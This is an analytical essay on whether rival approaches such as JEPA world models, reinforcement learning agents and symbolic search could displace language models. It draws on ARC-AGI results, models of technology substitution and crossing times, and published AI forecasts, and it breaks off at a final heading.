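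LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a camera image into a list of numbers. A second network takes that list and a possible action, such as moving a robot's arm to the left, and predicts the list for the next moment. Because it predicts this list rather than every pixel, it can ignore details like the movement of leaves. To plan, the system uses the second network to test many actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

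If the first network turned every scene into the same list, the second would always predict correctly and the system would learn nothing. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) prevents this by forcing the lists to spread out evenly in every direction. The system also learns to propose actions while learning to predict their results. Compared with earlier JEPAs, LeWAM raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve touching objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and it planned 32 times as fast.

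This is rapid progress by a rival, but only compared with its own predecessors. LeCun and Randall Balestriero challenged language models more directly in October 2026. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports their claim that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up, JEPAs could win in robotics, where a machine has to predict physical events quickly. It would be much weaker evidence that they could win in programming or mathematics, where text already records most of what a model needs to know.

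### Agents that learn mainly from experience

A language model begins by imitating what people have written. Some researchers would rather build an agent that acts, sees what happens and learns from the result. Many such systems learn to estimate how much future reward each situation will bring, and correct the estimate after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + estimate for the next situation − old estimate).

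If a move leads to a better situation than the agent expected, the estimate goes up. The agent doesn't need human examples, so it might discover strategies that no person has written down.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence this way. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is valued at $5 billion. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, left another start-up in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

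Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, wants to fix a weakness of ordinary networks, which gradually lose the ability to learn as they train on a long series of changing tasks. Sutton's group found that a network keeps learning if the training program regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units. Networks still forget old skills, but in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that this can be fixed and that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

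There seems to be no published test of either company's system against a language model of similar cost. AlphaZero's success is encouraging, but chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games overnight. An agent that had to learn medicine by treating patients would get far less feedback, and its mistakes would do harm. Language-model developers already use reinforcement learning after the first stage of training and could keep increasing its share, so the rival approach might prove right without displacing them.

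### Symbolic search

Symbolic systems work with explicit rules or programs that a person can read. Researchers often test them on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A symbolic solver can search through short programs until it finds one that reproduces all the examples.

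Case and Danger built such a solver without a neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It prefers programs that describe the examples most briefly. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. That score is close to that of the third-best contest entry of 2025, at less than one five-thousandth of the cost. Combined with the neural system that won that year's contest, it scored 31.5%. The winner alone had scored 24.0%, though on a different set of hidden puzzles.

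Within a year, systems based on language models had scored much higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in 2026 reached 91.25%. In another leading entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), several copies of a language model write programs that might solve a puzzle and test them on the examples, and another copy inspects and revises the results. This system scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard.

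Symbolic researchers had the idea of searching for a correct program, but a neural network now writes the candidates. In Frieder's system, that network is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model in which three of every four layers are linear. The entry therefore takes both its network design and its problem-solving method from rivals, but it is still a large language model trained by deep learning.

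### The gains on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests the abilities that advocates of world models and of learning from experience say language models lack. It puts the player in an unfamiliar two-dimensional game without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game.

The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best models scored under 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November results come from two articles by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

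| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best available | Under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The same two changes had already tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 points in the standard setup, and the adapted setup added the last 37, so Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) is only partly right to credit the setup for Astra's near-perfect result.

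ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in logical form and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. In other words, a language model built a small symbolic world model of each game in text. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. LeCun could reply that a game with a few rules is much easier to describe in text than a kitchen, but the result undermines the claim that a model needs a different design to build a world model at all.

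It's hard to tell whether progress on such tests has sped up. Percentage scores exaggerate bursts, because even steady progress moves them slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in the middle. The log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), partly correct for this. Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that test in May 2025, and Mowshowitz quotes 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The log-odds therefore rose by 6.6 in 18 months, or 0.37 a month. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from 1% to 79% in about eight months, which raised the log-odds by 5.9, or 0.74 a month.

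So scores rose about twice as fast on the newer test. The comparison is rough because a unit on one test may not represent the same amount of skill as a unit on the other. ARC-AGI-3 may also have offered some easy gains at first, such as the better memory handling that OpenAI found.

### Did a rival cause any of this?

Language-model developers' progress on ARC-AGI-3 was probably not a response to a rival technology. No world model or experience-based agent had posted a score they needed to beat. The developers had been using reinforcement learning to train models to reason since 2024, and they were competing hard with one another. The test itself may have influenced them by giving them a public target. If so, they were responding to criticism, which can happen even if the critics have no working alternative.

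Rivals clearly helped make attention more efficient. The linear layers in Kimi K3 and the Qwen models descend from work on alternatives to the transformer, so their use is spillover. But attention was becoming more efficient before Mamba appeared in December 2023. In 2019, researchers had proposed sharing keys and values between attention units and letting each token read only part of the text. Demand for models that can handle long documents and for agents that work for hours would have led developers to make attention more efficient anyway.

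The borrowed design does not appear to have made progress faster than usual. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns training compute into quality about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which it had released a year earlier. That figure includes the linear layers and every other change to the design, data and training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. K3's gain is close to that trend. This comparison can't settle the matter, because it relies on one company's estimate and the two figures may measure efficiency differently.

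### What ties laboratories to the incumbent

Firms have most reason to defend an old technology when they have a large sunk investment in it and can't adopt the new one. But AI firms can adopt new network designs. Alibaba and Moonshot adopted linear attention as soon as they found it useful, and their customers may not have noticed. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has bet that someone will find a design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. A laboratory that expects such a design has good reason to look for it itself.

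Laboratories' chips commit them to neural networks in general more than to language models. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls the company "anti-LLM", but it will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which laboratories also use for language models. If the company succeeds, today's data centres will keep their value. Symbolic search on ordinary processors, or an agent that runs on 20 watts, could make many of them unnecessary.

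Existing software is built more specifically for attention. Moonshot's engineers had to write new low-level code to train K3's linear layers quickly, and change how servers reuse results from text they have already processed. With ordinary attention, a server can save its results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse any part of them. A linear layer combines everything into one table, so the server has to save copies of the table at suitable points.

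Moonshot's prices show what this is worth. Input that the server has already read costs $0.30 per million tokens, and new input costs $3.00. In coding work, servers can reuse more than 90% of the input, so at 90% the average price is

0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3.00 = $0.57.

Without reusable memory, customers would pay about five times as much for input, which could easily cancel the advantage of a cheaper design. The lack of a complementary technology is the same kind of problem that delayed new chip-printing machines.

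The barrier is getting lower, however. Moonshot published its code, and Z.ai has already used the same linear layer in GLM-5.3-Flash. Researchers can convert a trained transformer into a hybrid instead of starting again, so a laboratory keeps some of its investment in the old model. AI also does more of the programming. An early version of K3 did most of the Moonshot team's work on speeding up low-level code. If models can write the missing software for a new design in weeks, the incumbent's head start in software will last much less time than it used to.

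Companies are most likely to defend an established technology deliberately when switching to its rival would be most expensive, and in AI the most expensive switch would be away from deep learning itself. If a new method made large data centres unnecessary, their owners would have a strong reason to improve neural networks. No rival to deep learning is currently close enough to replacing it to worry them.

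### The Rush and Frankle wager

The AI researcher Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, another AI researcher, that "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027.

Forecasters favour Frankle, though by very different margins. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability for the same proposition rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% by that November, with 19 forecasters. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the probability in *Is attention all you need?* was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

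Part of the gap may reflect doubt about what counts as "Transformer-like". One Manifold trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many smaller networks, and reported that Rush would count them as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about models that mix attention with state-space layers, but only a fellow trader replied, offering an opinion.

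With less than a month left, Frankle is very likely to win. The best models come from companies that keep their designs secret, so it would be hard to show that a model without attention has taken the lead. Even the leading open-weight hybrids keep some attention. Rush's best chance is a ruling that a hybrid with mostly linear layers isn't Transformer-like, and proof that such a hybrid leads most of the tests. If hybrids count as Transformer-like, Frankle could win even if the leading model had replaced most of its attention layers.

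## How much would acceleration change a forecast of displacement?

Acceleration in the incumbent changes a forecast most when the incumbent and the rival improve at similar rates. A small acceleration can then delay displacement by decades, whereas even a large one delays it by only a few months if the rival improves far faster. Forecasters can seldom tell in time whether the incumbent is accelerating, so they have to allow for several possibilities.

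### The crossing time

Suppose the incumbent performs G times as well as the rival today. The incumbent improves at a continuous yearly rate a and the rival at a rate b. After t years the incumbent's performance has grown by a factor of e^(at) and the rival's by e^(bt), so the rival catches up when

G × e^(at) = e^(bt).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(G) + at = bt, and therefore

crossing time = ln(G) ÷ (b − a).

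Continuous rates are lower than the equivalent yearly percentages. A rate of 0.3 means growth of 35% a year, because e^0.3 is 1.35, and a rate of 0.6 means growth of 82%.

If an incumbent is four times as good as its rival and improves at 0.3 a year, while the rival improves at 0.6, the rival catches up after ln 4 ÷ (0.6 − 0.3) = 4.6 years. The table shows what happens if the incumbent's rate changes as soon as the rival appears.

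| Change in the incumbent's rate | Rate (a) | Crossing time | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 | 4.6 years | |
| Rises by 0.1 for three years | 0.4, then 0.3 | 5.6 years | 1.0 year |
| Rises by 0.1 for good | 0.4 | 6.9 years | 2.3 years |
| A quarter of the rival's rate spills over | 0.45 | 9.2 years | 4.6 years |
| Half of the rival's rate spills over | 0.6 | Never | |
| Falls by 0.1 for good | 0.2 | 3.5 years | −1.2 years |

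A temporary burst of faster improvement delays the crossing much less than a lasting one. Three years at the higher rate give the incumbent an extra 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, and the rival closes the gap by 0.3 a year, so it needs one more year to catch up. Stockfish's burst after 2020 belongs in this row because it faded within a few years. A forecaster who assumes such a burst will continue indefinitely will predict a crossing date that is much too late.

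Spillover has a larger effect here because the faster the rival improves, the more it speeds up the incumbent. If half of the rival's rate of improvement spills over in this example, the two improve equally quickly and the gap never closes.

The last row is included because some threatened incumbents slow down, as hard disks did. A fall of 0.1 in the rate brings the crossing forward by 1.2 years, while a rise of the same size delays it by 2.3 years. A forecaster who thinks the two are equally likely should therefore expect an average crossing time of 5.2 years, rather than the 4.6 years implied by the unchanged rate.

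Shared outside causes make the historical record hard to interpret, but they don't change the crossing time if they speed up both technologies equally. If cheaper chips add 0.1 to both rates, for example, b − a stays the same.

### When the two rates are close

The formula divides by the difference between the rates, so when that difference is small, a small change in either rate changes the forecast a lot. In this table the incumbent again starts four times as good as its rival, and its rate rises permanently by 0.1.

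| Difference between the rates before the rise | Crossing time without the rise | Crossing time with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.6 | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.3 | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.2 | 6.9 years | 13.9 years |
| 0.15 | 9.2 years | 27.7 years |
| 0.1 | 13.9 years | Never |

How much the sailing ship effect matters depends on how much faster the rival is improving. If the rival's yearly rate is at least 0.6 above the incumbent's, a rise of 0.1 in the incumbent's rate delays the crossing in this example by half a year at most. If the rival's rate is only slightly higher, the crossing date is almost impossible to predict, because an error of a few hundredths in either rate can move it by years.

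Errors in measuring the incumbent's lead matter less, because the formula uses only the logarithm of G, but they aren't negligible. If the incumbent were eight times as good as the rival instead of four, the crossing time would be ln(8) ÷ 0.3 = 6.9 years, the same as with a permanent acceleration of 0.1. A forecaster who doesn't know the lead to within a factor of two has at least as much to gain from measuring it properly as from studying whether incumbents improve faster when a rival appears.

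*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a similar example, in which a competitor to solar panels costs a third as much and never gets cheaper, while the price of solar panels falls at a rate of 0.10 a year. Solar becomes the cheaper of the two after about 11 years, which is ln(3) ÷ 0.10. If the competitor's price also fell, at a rate of 0.05 a year, solar would take about 22 years, twice as long.

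### From better performance to displacement

Overtaking the incumbent on performance doesn't mean replacing it. The standard way to forecast the replacement itself comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. If s is the rival's share of the market, their model is

growth in s per year = k × s × (1 − s).

The rival gains slowly at first, when few people use it, and slowly at the end, when few are left to switch, so s follows an S-curve over time. The logarithm of s ÷ (1 − s) follows a straight line with slope k, which makes the model easy to use. If a rival's share goes from 5% to 10% in a year, k is about 0.75, and the model predicts that the share will reach 50% in about three more years and 90% in about six.

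Fisher and Pry found that the curve fitted data from a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well. But the model assumes k never changes once a takeover has begun, so in the model every rival that gains a foothold eventually wins and the incumbent has no way to respond. If the data come from takeovers that succeeded, a good fit can't show whether every takeover that begins also finishes. Among chip-printing machines, three of the ten new generations never became dominant.

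One can connect the model to the crossing time by assuming that buyers respond to relative performance. Suppose the ratio of the rival's share to the incumbent's equals the ratio of their performance raised to a power c, where a higher c means that buyers care more about performance. Filatrella and De Liso's simulations use this rule with c = 1. Then

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = c × ((b − a) × t − ln(G)).

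This is a Fisher–Pry line with k = c × (b − a), and the rival reaches half the market exactly at the crossing time. With c = 3, the earlier example gives these dates:

| Incumbent's rate | Rival reaches 10% | Rival reaches 50% | Rival reaches 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 0.3 | 2.2 years | 4.6 years | 7.1 years |
| Rises to 0.4 for good | 3.3 years | 6.9 years | 10.6 years |

Acceleration makes the whole takeover take 50% longer, so the later stages are delayed by more years than the early ones. Treating k as constant assumes that neither technology changes its pace, which is the point in dispute.

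In *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil criticise the older models for treating products as fixed while people adopt them. In their simulation, buyers compare what each technology offers for its price. When they made the old technology improve in a burst as the new one emerged, the new one's takeover paused and later resumed. They compare this with American shipping records, which they interpret as showing a 30-year delay in the shift to steam after fast clippers appeared in 1845.

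The simulation shows that a burst of improvement could cause such a pause, but not that one did, because Dattee and colleagues built the burst into the model. A takeover also pauses if the rival stops improving, since only the difference between the two rates of improvement matters. In their own account, steam resumed its advance around 1875 because of better engines and cheaper steel, which suggests a stalled rival at least as strongly as a revived incumbent.

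Their evidence on memory chips is more useful to a forecaster. They looked at ten occasions between 1978 and 2005 when a new generation of DRAM, the main memory in computers, overtook the previous one in storage per dollar. On nine of them, sales of the old generation dropped sharply in the same period, and on the tenth the drop came about a year later. A smooth curve fitted to sales before the crossing would have missed these drops. Memory chips are close to interchangeable, so buyers had little reason to keep buying the old generation. Where switching is that easy, the crossing time is a good guide to when the incumbent will lose its sales, unlike its market share beforehand.

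### Improvement in steps

The crossing formula also assumes that both technologies improve smoothly. The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis found that improvement comes in spurts after long periods of no change. In their lighting example, gas-discharge lamps stagnated and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, then improved substantially after almost 20 years and regained the lead.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts how long a technology's performance will stay flat and how large the next jump will be. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, monitors and car batteries, by forecasting the last five years of each record from the earlier years. The table gives the median errors of the versions that used only past performance.

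| Forecasting method | Median error (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No improvement at all for five years | 0.24 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |

A forecast of no improvement beat both the S-curve and exponential growth. Sood and colleagues tracked the best product on sale, which in some markets didn't change for years. The average wait between improvements was about 20 years for incandescent bulbs but only 15 months for magnetic storage. The result is therefore weaker evidence about technologies that improve every few months. Step And Wait was also the best method, or tied for best, for only 10 of the 25 technologies, so forecasters still need to know the particular case.

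Improvement that comes in steps can easily be mistaken for acceleration. Suppose an incumbent improves by a factor of 2.5 in a single step every three years, an average rate of about 0.3. An analyst who measures two years without a step finds a rate of zero, and one who measures two years with a step finds about 0.46. If the rival happened to appear between those two periods, the incumbent would seem to have accelerated in response.

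The lead can also switch more than once. LCD monitors first passed cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996. Sony kept investing in cathode-ray tubes, which regained the lead for a few years before losing it decisively in 2001. A forecast of when LCD would overtake could have been right with either date, so forecasters need to specify whether they mean the first crossing or a lasting one. LCD's main selling point, however, was that it took up less space, and it led on that measure from the start.

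Sood and colleagues also found that as the number of competing technologies in a market rose, improvements became smaller and less frequent. They attribute this to the technologies dividing a limited supply of money and researchers. The finding is far from conclusive, because the study covered only six markets and counted competitors instead of measuring how threatening they were. But it is one of the few results here that doesn't come from picking famous contests, and it's a good reason to include a slowdown among the scenarios.

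### How far off are trend forecasts?

Farmer and Lafond measured how well extending past trends would have predicted technology costs. For 53 technologies, from transistors to milk production, they made forecasts from each past date up to 20 years ahead, using the previous six years of data. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the average rate plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. The expected squared error of a forecast made t years ahead from m past yearly changes is then roughly proportional to

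t + t² ÷ m.

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in estimating the average rate. With m = 5, the typical forecast error is five times as large ten years ahead as it is one year ahead. The real errors grew in roughly this way, but they were larger than the simplest version of the formula predicts because a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula for that.

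The table gives the probability that the rival is ahead in a given year in the example with G = 4, calculated with their adjusted formula. I assume that each technology has ten past yearly changes on record and yearly noise of 0.3, which is between their figures for transistors (0.24) and DRAM (0.38).

| Scenario | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent's rate stays at 0.3 | 16% | 53% | 74% |
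| Rate rises to 0.4 for good | 11% | 40% | 60% |
| A quarter of the rival's rate spills over | 8% | 34% | 52% |

With forecast error included, the formula that gave a crossing time of 4.6 years leaves a one-in-four chance that the rival is still behind after ten years. The typical error in the ratio between the two technologies five years ahead is a factor of about 4.5, which is larger than the rival's original handicap. If the established technology accelerates permanently, the probability that the rival is ahead after ten years falls by 14 percentage points. That change is substantial but smaller than the uncertainty already in the forecast.

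Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes in their main test, as one would expect if rates of improvement were fairly stable. An analyst should therefore estimate the incumbent's normal rate from its longest reliable record rather than its latest burst. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. If established technologies often sped up under threat, one might expect it to be faster than predicted. But the data don't record which technologies faced a rival, so the average could hide an effect in some of them.

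### How much data would reveal an acceleration?

The obvious remedy is to check whether the incumbent has already sped up. Suppose its yearly log growth varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that each year's variation is independent. With n years of data on each side of the rival's arrival, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.15 × √(2 ÷ n).

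For a rise of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero, we would need 18 years of data before the threat and 18 years after it (n = 18), but the rival would win in about seven years. With seven years of data on each side, the rise would have to be at least 0.16 to reach two standard errors, which is more than the increase in the scenario where a quarter of the rival's progress spills over.

Even with 18 years of data, random variation would push the estimate below the threshold about half the time if the true rise were exactly 0.1. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would take about 35 years of data on each side.

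Noise of 0.15 is also optimistic for fast-moving technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to be noisier. Applying the same calculation to some of their figures gives:

| Technology | Average yearly rate | Yearly noise | Years needed on each side | Years of data they had in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 18 | 34 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 46 | 38 |
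| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 82 | 20 |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.38 | 116 | 37 |

None of these records is long enough, even if a rival had arrived exactly halfway through. Fast years tend to cluster, and allowing for the amount of clustering that best matched the forecast errors raises the requirement for solar panels from 18 years to about 34. A fair test also requires subtracting the progress of an equally noisy comparison technology, which alone would double the original 18 years to 36.

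In a random walk, more frequent measurements add little to an estimate of the average rate, because the estimate depends only on the first and last values. The values in between cancel out. Monthly benchmark scores over three years would therefore be little more informative than two scores three years apart. More frequent scores would help if the noise were only measurement error around a steady trend, but Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average.

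Combining contests makes acceleration easier to detect. If ten independent incumbents each sped up by 0.1, a study could detect the average rise with about two years of data on each side of each rival's arrival. But it would have to include the contests in which the incumbent did not speed up.

Acceleration is hard to detect, so a record that shows none and a burst that lasts two or three years are both weak evidence about whether a technology's improvement accelerated.

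### Making the forecast

The data won't show which scenario is true, so a forecaster should run several and weight them. The forecaster should first specify the use, the measure of performance and the date, then estimate both technologies' rates of improvement from long records and calculate when the newer one overtakes the older, with and without acceleration. If the two answers differ by only a few months, the question needs no more work, but if they differ by a decade, the forecast should be a wide range.

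Suppose the forecaster gives 60% to no change in the incumbent's rate, 25% to a permanent rise of 0.1 and 15% to spillover of a quarter. Using the probabilities in the earlier table, the chance that the rival is ahead after ten years is

0.60 × 74% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.15 × 52% = 67%.

Ignoring acceleration would have given 74%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a forecaster who expects a firm response can put more on the second scenario. But no weighting of these three scenarios can give less than 52%.

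Even a rival that is ahead may not displace the incumbent, because the incumbent may absorb it. Robinson, in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, warns that simple models of competition are misleading, since technologies probably develop as much by complementing one another and evolving together as by competing. Fitting a Fisher–Pry curve requires classing every product as either old or new, which doesn't work for a language model with linear layers in three quarters of its network and attention in the rest.

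Absorption therefore needs its own probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the incumbent will have absorbed the rival after ten years if the rival's approach is ahead by then, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that a rival that is ahead and hasn't been absorbed displaces the incumbent. The forecast becomes:

| Outcome after ten years | With acceleration scenarios | Ignoring acceleration | Ignoring absorption |
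| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | 40% | 44% | 67% |
| Absorption | 33% | 35% | |
| Extension | 26% | 21% | 33% |

In this example, leaving out acceleration changes the probability of displacement by 4 percentage points, and leaving out absorption changes it by 27. The figures depend on the assumed probabilities, but absorption would have to be quite unlikely before acceleration mattered more. The two also aren't independent, because spillover and absorption both involve borrowing from the rival. A forecaster who expects a lot of spillover should therefore also raise the probability of absorption.

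The 40% estimate for displacement is probably still too high, because users may keep the incumbent after a better rival exists. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021) point out in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* that disruption isn't certain when a new technology enters a market, and that some customers use both. The rival may also lack complements, a problem that helped stretch one takeover in lithography to eleven years. A forecaster can allow for this by adding a delay between the crossing and the takeover, or by separately estimating what share of users will have switched by the chosen date.

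New data should then shift the weights gradually. If yearly noise is 0.15, five years of growth averaging 0.4 are about three times as likely when the incumbent's rate has risen from 0.3 to 0.4 as when it has stayed at 0.3. A forecaster who considered only those two possibilities and started with a 25% chance of the rise should raise that to about 50%. The same five years would fail the usual test of statistical significance, so someone who waited for a significant result would still be using the original forecast.

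## What do published AI forecasts assume about displacement?

Few published AI forecasts give a probability that something will displace current methods, but most imply an answer. Some extend trends in what AI can do, some assume today's methods will stall until a new approach arrives, and others assume AI systems will find their own successors. Results from the past 18 months are evidence against an early stall, but only weak evidence about whether a rival will eventually displace current methods.

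### Extending a trend

The best-known trend comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The paper timed people on software tasks and estimated the length of task that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. Across successive models, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour by early 2025. A month of full-time work is roughly 167 hours, which would take about 7.4 more doublings, so the trend reaches month-long tasks in mid-2029. If the length instead doubles about every four months, as it did in 2024, the trend reaches month-long tasks in 2027.

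The best argument for this method is that the forecaster doesn't need to know where the next gain will come from. Between 2019 and 2025, developers began training models on human feedback and then training them to reason, and the tasks the models could complete kept getting longer.

A trend in results can still slow if the inputs behind it grow more slowly. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reports that the compute behind leading models had been growing 4.5-fold a year, but forecasts growth of about 3.5-fold a year, or possibly much less. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, which developers probably won't keep lengthening. Over three years, compute would grow 43-fold at the 3.5-fold rate, compared with 91-fold at the old one. Extending the old trend in task length therefore assumes that something else will make up for the slower growth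 in compute.

### Expecting current methods to stall

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025, *Foom and Doom 1*) expects language models never to reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He argues that they get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text, which produces impressive results quickly but, he expects, will limit them to what people already know. The human brain shows that a different learning algorithm is possible, since people invented farming and science without anyone to imitate. Byrnes expects someone to build "brain-like" AI in "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly between 2030 and 2050, but adds that nobody really knows.

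The early end of that range is plausible. Language models went from barely existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning was a minor research area as recently as 2012. One reader of the post added that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Many more people could then afford to experiment with new approaches. The reader thought such arguments justified at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years, not counting the progress of language models.

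Yann LeCun, who is building world models at AMI Labs, has given a shorter deadline. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that the current paradigm had three to five years left, and that by then nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. His prediction allows for language models in a lesser role, such as handling conversation for a world model, which would be closer to absorption than to displacement. Richard Sutton's case rests on the supply of data, because people have written a limited amount of text, while an agent that learns by acting produces new experience for as long as it runs.

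The argument about a ceiling has held up worst. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how a problem can stay unsolved for decades despite a $1 million prize. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that was found with Claude and that no human text had contained, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Another reader of Byrnes's post had pointed out that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can be used to reward a correct answer that nobody knew in advance.

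So language models can go beyond existing knowledge, at least where a computer can check the result. Byrnes's own test is whether an AI can found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. This is harder to train for because a company provides slow and ambiguous feedback.

### Expecting AI to find its successor

The third kind of forecast assumes that AI will take over the search for better methods. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In Understanding AI's summary, AI systems soon reach human-level intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves. In the scenario, automated researchers give the language model a new kind of internal memory in 2027, so it no longer has to do all its reasoning in text. The scenario therefore assumes that current methods last until AI systems built with them develop replacements.

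The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended a later date in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, arguing that human-level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, has been sceptical because limits on computing power and data from human experts could hold such systems back.

The strongest argument for these forecasts is that they don't depend on which approach succeeds. If language models have a fatal flaw, a million automated researchers might find the alternative sooner than people would. Byrnes disagrees and expects language models to help in that search only as much as other research tools have.

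| Forecast | Date | What happens to current methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's trend in task length, extended | Month-long tasks in 2027 to 2029 | They keep improving, or something equally good takes over unnoticed |
| LeCun | 2028 to 2030 | They lose their central role |
| Byrnes | About 2030 to 2050 | Brain-like AI displaces them |
| *AI 2027* | 2027 | They automate research and produce their successors |
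| Greenblatt | By 2032 | The same |

These dates refer to different events, so the forecasts don't contradict each other. Language models could complete month-long tasks in 2028 and still be displaced by brain-like AI in 2040.

### What researchers said when asked

One survey came close to asking researchers whether current AI approaches will be displaced. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), published it in March with an expert panel's report on the future of AI research. The survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that there were 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*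 says the panel found that current systems are poor at long-term planning and cannot learn continuously, among other weaknesses.

The survey question asked only about scaling up current approaches, and it covered all of them, although people often cite the result as a vote against language models. A researcher who thinks that language models need a better memory would answer "unlikely", and so would one who thinks that the whole field must start again. The result doesn't separate the first researcher, who expects extension, from the second, who expects displacement.

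The sample is also a problem, because most respondents worked outside the laboratories that train the largest models, although this leaves them with less money at stake in the answer. Company researchers made up 19% of the sample, and 24% of respondents did not give the majority answer, so the headline figure is consistent with every company researcher in the survey thinking that scaling would succeed.

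These opinions are more than 20 months old, and current approaches have changed considerably since then. A new survey would be more useful if it asked separately about the transformer, training on text, and neural networks in general.

### Does the trend already include a displacement?

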